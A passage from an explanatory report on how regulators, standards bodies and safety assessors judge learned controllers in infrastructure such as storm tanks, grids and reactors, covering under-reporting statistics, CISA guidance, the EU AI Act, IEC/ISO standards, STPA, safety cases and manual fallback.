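This method estimates that only about four crashes were missing from both lists, when the true number was 36. It assumes that the lists are independent, but a serious crash that blocks two lanes is likely to appear in both, while a minor one is likely to appear in neither. Databases of AI incidents probably have the same problem, since they draw on many of the same news stories.

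Under-reporting weakens any claim based on silence in a simple way. If each failure has a probability q of becoming public, then no reports in n hours of operation support, at 95% confidence:

failure rate < 3 / (q × n)

Suppose all the learned controllers in the world's water works had run for a total of 3 million hours without a reported failure. With perfect reporting, that would suggest less than one failure per million hours. If only one failure in 20 becomes public, it would suggest less than one per 50,000 hours. In reality, nobody knows what fraction of failures becomes public or the total operating hours, because operators don't have to disclose how many learned controllers they run or for how long.

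Limited access to data also makes deployments hard to evaluate. Gu and Han note that consultants and contractors hold much of the data on the Nashville corridor, which makes impartial evaluation indirect even for state-funded researchers. Outsiders studying a private gas plant usually have only a press release to work from.

A command that a guardrail rejects causes no accident, so it appears only in the operator's own log, although it may be the best available warning about the controller. The I-24 team is unusual in publishing how often its guardrails acted. If other operators published the same count, along with hours in service and the dates of software changes, an absence of accidents would become somewhat informative.

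## What regulators, standards and safety assessors accept

No one yet has decades of failure records for learned controllers, so regulators, standards committees and safety assessors must use expert judgement to decide which ones may run a plant. The amount of evidence behind these judgements varies widely.

### Advice from nine government agencies

The most direct official advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US agency wrote with eight others from the United States and six allied countries. It describes predictive machine-learning models as typically used at the operational levels of a site, from field devices to site-wide supervision, and language models as typically used at the business levels, perhaps on data exported from the plant. In a list of ten risks, the agencies advise that language models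 "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, because AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information.

Most of the ten risks can affect any learned system, so they are no reason to treat language models separately. These include drift, poor training data, false alarms, added complexity and the loss of operators' skills. The agencies also describe language models, predictive models and deep-learning systems as often opaque. Only invented information and prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input) mainly concern language models. Those two risks are good reasons for caution about language models, but they don't show that a reinforcement-learned policy is fit to make the same decisions. The guidance mentions reinforcement learning only as one way of training a model and contains no ruling on it, which an operator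 could mistake for permission.

Safety decisions are also hard to identify. A language model that decides whether to trip a plant clearly makes one. But setting a tank's target level to 7 m just before a cloudburst can cause a flood, even though the operator may regard the target as a matter of pumping costs.

The advice on running these systems applies to every kind of learned controller:

- **Oversight:** Operators should limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Their logs should distinguish the AI from people and other machines.
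- **Drift:** Operators should set safe bounds for the equipment, watch for departures from them, and keep validating the model.
- **Fallback:** Every AI-enabled process should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds that determine when. Contracts with suppliers should let the operator switch AI features off.

CISA and its partners advise operators to refine their models continuously with new plant data. This may reduce drift, but each update can also invalidate the hours of testing done on the previous version. They also advise validating updates in a simulator first, which helps only to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

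The guidance is voluntary and includes no failure rates or trials of learned controllers. Its contributors included BP and several cybersecurity companies, so it draws on practical experience, mostly in security. The only worked example is a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Its stated risk is replacing equipment too early, so the example offers little help in judging a controller that moves a valve.

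### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems as high-risk by their use rather than their technology. The high-risk systems listed in Annex III include those intended as safety components in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The same requirements apply to a supervised model, a reinforcement-learned policy and a language model used in the same role.

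It is less clear whether an ordinary controller is a safety component. The Act's definition includes any component whose failure endangers health, safety or property, which would cover many pump controllers. However, a recital (an explanatory passage without binding force) describes infrastructure safety components as ones that protect the system but are not needed for it to function. On that reading, a water-pressure monitor qualifies, but the controller that runs the pumps may not. The storm tank may fall outside the list because it drains water rather than supplying it.

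For a high-risk system, the main technical duties are:

| Subject | Duty in the Act as adopted | Difficulty for a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Record events automatically; users keep the logs for at least six months | Serious storms may be years apart |
| Human oversight | Let people understand the system's limits, override it and stop it | Stopping a storm tank's pumps is dangerous |
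| Robustness | Resist errors and faults, for example through backups or fail-safe plans | The Act sets no failure rate |
| Continued learning | Reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs | This does not limit how far the policy may change |

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Changes through continued learning do not count as substantial if the provider defined them in advance and included them in the first assessment. A policy that updates every week could keep its legal approval even though its test record starts over with each update. Providers of critical-infrastructure systems also assess their own conformity, without needing an outside assessor.

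The Act could improve the incident record, because providers must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it. They would not have to report an unsafe command that a shield blocked.

These high-risk duties under the EU AI Act do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Lawmakers based the high-risk classification on their judgement of how much harm a failure could do, not on measurements of how often learned controllers fail.

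### Functional safety standards

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the standard that defines safety integrity levels (SILs), mentions artificial intelligence mainly as a technique for correcting faults, and recommends against it at SIL 2 and above. For ordinary control, the related process-industry standard, IEC 61511, allows an operator to use a controller with no safety rating, but the operator may credit it with reducing risk by at most a factor of ten. A learned controller can therefore run the tank if the float switch and emergency gate provide the rest of the protection.

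The committee's first detailed treatment of the subject is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it offers information and sets no requirements. It combines two classifications. The first concerns the technology:

- Class I can meet existing functional-safety standards.
- Class II cannot fully meet them, but additional methods can make up the difference.
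- Class III has no known set of methods that would be sufficient.

The second classification describes how the AI is used. At levels A1 and A2, the AI is part of the safety-related system, and automatic decision-making is possible at A1 but not at A2. At B1 and B2, engineers use AI only to develop that system. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D, separation prevents any effect.

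A learned tank controller usually belongs at level C because it influences how often the float switch has to act. If the switch fails in at most 1 of 100 demands and the water reaches it twice a year, the tank floods at most once every 50 years on average. If a retrained controller saves electricity by keeping the tank fuller, and the water then reaches the switch ten times a year, the limit rises to once every 10 years.

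The report's introduction, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces unchanged, warns that in continued learning, new observations can steer a model towards common cases and away from rare but critical ones. It also warns that continuous improvement undermines verification, because the model's behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. These warnings are hard to reconcile with the agencies' advice to keep refining models. An operator can satisfy both by training new versions offline and treating each release as a new controller. The report's recommended architectures include one that switches to another system when a detector finds a problem, which is close to Simplex, and one with a supervision function that keeps behaviour within safe limits, which is close to the shield.

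A successor to TR 5469 that will set requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body, gives the scope of the first part as AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system containing AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. BSI, the British standards body, describes the series as applicable to all AI technologies, with details on machine learning. In May 2026 the first part was still a project, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain examples, was a committee draft whose comment period had closed on 11 April. TR 5469, which was still current in August, gives assessors a well-organised description of the problem, but they have no finished standard to certify against.

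### Nuclear and grid regulators

Nuclear regulators have published plans and principles but have not set a threshold for accepting learned controllers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) distinguishes levels of use, from systems that give people insights to systems that operate without human involvement. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American regulators, relates the level of scrutiny needed to a system's autonomy and the consequences of its failure. Both documents draw mainly on experience with conventional nuclear software because learned reactor control has almost no operating record.

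The North American reliability standards keep responsibility with people by requiring certified system operators in real-time control positions, regardless of what advisory software they use. In 2025 Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, issued non-binding guidance that companies should manage the risks of AI in proportion to its use. CISA refers infrastructure operators to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary and covers every sector. None of these documents gives a failure rate below which a learned grid controller is acceptable, so the grid operator has to make the case for its controller and persuade an assessor.

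### Finding the hazards

A safety argument starts with what could go wrong. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control instead of chains of broken parts. The analyst lists losses and hazards, draws the control structure, and asks how each control action could be unsafe. For the tank's action "run the pumps", there are four kinds of unsafe action:

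- The controller doesn't run the pumps while a storm fills the tank.
- It runs them when the river is too high to take more water.
- It starts them too late.
- It stops them too soon, for example in a lull between two cloudbursts.

Nobody can trace why a trained network would do any of these. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) replace part of the analysis with experiments. They divide a task into phases and test the trained policy in each while varying disturbances such as sensor noise, delays and wind. They use the failures to set operating limits and to change the training, then repeat the process.

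Their example is a simulated delivery drone. When it had to fly around a tree, its success rate fell as the wind rose:

| Wind (m/s) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

One study of a learned drone controller concludes that the policy is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s, with obstacles like those in training. The data do not support this. Each reported rate apparently comes from 20 flights, and one failure in 20 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 22%. Even without wind, the drone came closer to obstacles than the required 0.25 m. The study then changes the reward and adds training in wind, but does not report whether this helped.

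The method is still useful for finding questions that an average score hides. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that it is not guaranteed to find every way a system can fail. It also takes time. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), three analysts met regularly for about six months to do two STPA studies, one of them on reinforcement learning for insulin delivery. That application was still at the research stage, so neither example shows how well the approach works on infrastructure in service.

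### A qualification test for reactor control

Ibrahim and Lim (2025), in *A Deterministic Assurance Framework for Licensable Explainable AI Grid-Interactive Nuclear Control*, propose a fixed test for load-following, in which a nuclear plant adjusts its output to demand. The controller under test moves the valve that feeds steam to the turbine. The test has eight scripted ten-minute scenarios, including a sudden rise in load, noisy sensors and cascading faults. In each one, the controller must spend no time in an unsafe state, keep turbine overspeed within 5%, and meet limits on two scores for tracking and severity. Failing any of these requirements in any scenario disqualifies the controller.

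This is stricter than scoring an average, and setting the limits in advance prevents anyone from adjusting them to fit the result. The learned controller passed. Two conventional designs, which Ibrahim and Lim had tuned with an optimiser to make the comparison fair, failed in some of the hardest scenarios.

The result is much weaker than the proposed format. Training included the same types of disturbance as the examination, and each scenario ran only once. Even if the eight scenarios were a random sample of real disturbances, eight passes would be compatible with a failure rate of 31%. A supplementary check with three random seeds reportedly gave uniform pass/fail outcomes for the controllers, which is hard to reconcile with the main finding that only the learned controller passes.

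The simulated plant has more serious problems:

- Ibrahim and Lim set the effects of temperature on the nuclear reaction to zero. In the published equations, the steam valve then has no influence on the core's power or temperature, so no choice of valve position could overheat the fuel.
- They model the grid as an infinite bus, which holds its frequency whatever one plant does. Yet they report different minimum frequencies for different controllers, so the code must contain something that the equations leave out.
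- The under-frequency trip is at 49 Hz on a 60 Hz grid. That would be a plausible limit on a 50 Hz grid, but here the frequency would have to fall by 11 Hz to reach it.

An assessor would have to settle all three before considering the pass marks. Ibrahim and Lim promise a public package for independent checking, but their data statement offers the code only on request. They recognise that a real application would need better physics, tests with physical hardware, and a Simplex-style supervisor. Their proposal is best treated as a template for an assessment, and its first result should not count towards a licence.

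### Arguments that have to survive doubt

The operator then has to combine such evidence in a safety case. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) draws on long experience of aircraft and nuclear systems to explain where such cases fail. It divides safety engineering into eight steps, from describing the environment to the final case. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident involving a modern aircraft came from a failure to check that the software met its specification, and the failures were in the requirements instead. They cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

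Verification, which aviation handles well, is harder for learned components because engineers can seldom check a trained network by understanding how it works. Bloomfield and Rushby think the remaining methods, such as random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), give very low confidence. They therefore recommend compensating through the architecture, for instance with a simple guard that engineers can verify thoroughly. They consider adjusting the model itself a poor substitute, because the protection would then depend on the component that is in doubt.

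The Assurance 2.0 method tries to prevent people from collecting only favourable evidence. An assurance case consists of claims, evidence and the argument connecting them. At each step, the supporting claims should together logically imply the claim above. Anyone can attach a "defeater", a stated reason for doubt, and the people making the case must refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

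The method also separates what engineers measured from what they want to conclude. For example, they may have measured that a tank did not flood in 30,000 hours and want to conclude that it will flood less than once in 10,000 hours next year. The measurement supports that conclusion only if the controller version and the distribution of storms stay the same.

Evidence for a claim is stronger when it would be unlikely if the claim were false. Suppose a good controller prevents flooding in 99.9% of heavy storms and a bad one in 90%. Ten heavy storms without a flood raise the odds that a controller is the good one by a factor of less than three. Ten dry weeks don't change the odds, because both controllers would get through them without a flood.

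Assurance 2.0 is weakest in how it decides that an argument is finished. Bloomfield and Rushby want conclusions to be "indefeasible", meaning that nobody can think of new information that would change the judgement. That depends on what the people involved can imagine, and the engineers who missed the sensor hazard might also have missed the corresponding defeater. The paper offers experience and reasoning, but no comparison showing that Assurance 2.0 finds more faults than an ordinary review.

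### A safety case for the storm tank

For a station like Gasan, the top claim might be: "With this version of the controller, control failures flood the street no more than once in 50 years, in storms up to the design storm." The design storm is the heaviest that the engineers undertake to handle. The case could support the claim as follows:

| Supporting claim | Main evidence | Doubt to answer |
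|---|---|---|
| The hazard list is adequate | STPA with operators, records of past floods | Could the outfall block? |
| The shield passes only commands from which full pumping can still hold the level below 10 m | Proof, measured pump capacity | What if a pump fails in mid-storm? |
| The shield receives the true level | Two gauges of different types, compared continuously | Could debris affect both? |
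| The float switch opens the emergency gate at 9.5 m | 300 tests without a failure, separate power supply | Do dry-weather tests represent a storm? |
| The water reaches 9.5 m at most twice a year | Simulated storms, shadow running, service records | Has the controller changed since? |
| Staff detect changes and can switch to the old pump rule | Drift alarms, rehearsed handovers | Will the change first appear in a storm? |

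The 50-year figure comes from the fourth and fifth claims together, by the calculation given for level C. The shield's proof covers any controller, but the rest of the case needs additional evidence for each design:

| Design | What the case must add or change |
|---|---|
| Supervised forecaster with MPC | Forecast errors in the heaviest storms; proof that the optimiser returns a plan in time or hands over |
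| Frozen RL policy | Tests with deliberate model mismatch; a shield check on every pump command |
| RL policy that keeps learning | Approval of each update, or a fifth claim that holds for any policy behind the shield |
| MARL policies at linked stations | One case for all the stations; an inflow bound that includes the neighbour's largest discharge; a joint release of new versions |
| LLM supervisor | A shield that also models the level controller; expiry times for setpoints; tests with misleading text; a fixed model version and stored answers |

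An operator who can't obtain this evidence could strengthen the guardrail by setting a lower limit in the shield. This would keep the water further from 9.5 m with almost any controller, but would leave the controller less room to save energy.

A short statement of the conditions should accompany the safety case, so that people at the station know when it stops applying. For example, approval might end if a pump is out of service for more than a day, if either gauge fails, or if anyone edits the prompt. Otherwise the operator could keep relying on a safety case that no longer matches the plant.

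### What strict rules could cost

Banning a learned controller still leaves the risks of whatever runs the system instead. On Interstate 24, a ban would have kept the older algorithm in use, which missed more than twice as many warnings as the learned policy. At the chemical plant where Yokogawa tested its controller, a ban would have left staff setting the valves by hand.

Requiring a person to approve every action can also achieve very little. The 67 controllers in Tennessee make 134 decisions a minute, so anyone asked to approve them all would soon do so without checking. People can instead supervise such a system by setting its limits and watching for unusual behaviour.

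The testing time needed also depends on how safe the controller must be. Suppose staff operating the tank by hand flood it once in 20,000 hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a learned controller does no worse takes 60,000 hours without a flood, or nearly seven years. Society may also demand more of machines than of people. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a judgement that the tolerable risk of death from autonomous vehicles is 100 times lower than from human drivers. Applying the same factor to the tank would lengthen the test to 6 million hours, or almost 700 years. A regulator who insisted on direct testing at that standard would in effect ban the controller, even if it were better than the staff.

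This objection is strong against banning a technology outright or judging it only by its hours of failure-free operation. It is much weaker against requiring a proven guardrail and an independent trip, because these let an operator gain much of the benefit without first showing that the controller is nearly perfect. It also assumes that the benefits are real, but several suppliers have published savings without the data needed to check them.

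### Whether people could still take over

Many of these rules rely on manual control as the last resort. CISA and its partners warn that operators may lose the skills this requires, and recommend training them to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised the same concern in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), noting that automation leaves people to handle the rare, difficult situations while removing the daily practice that would prepare them.

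The best measurements come from aviation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact despite little practice, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures. If plant operators are similar, they may remember how to start a pump but be slow to notice a faulty gauge.

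Two cyberattacks have shown that manual operation can work in organisations whose staff still know how to do it. After attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, crews went to substations and restored it by hand within about six hours. When ransomware hit the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro in 2019, some of its plants continued with manual procedures. Neither case involved a learned controller that had run the plant for years.

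There seems to be no public survey of whether operators of learned controllers could run their plants without the controllers. A timed drill would be better evidence than a survey, which would measure confidence more than ability. In the Gasan storm described at the start, staff have under 40 minutes to act. If they need 15 minutes to notice a fault and 30 to reach the pumps, manual control is too slow to count as a fallback in the safety case, and the old switching rule has to take over automatically.
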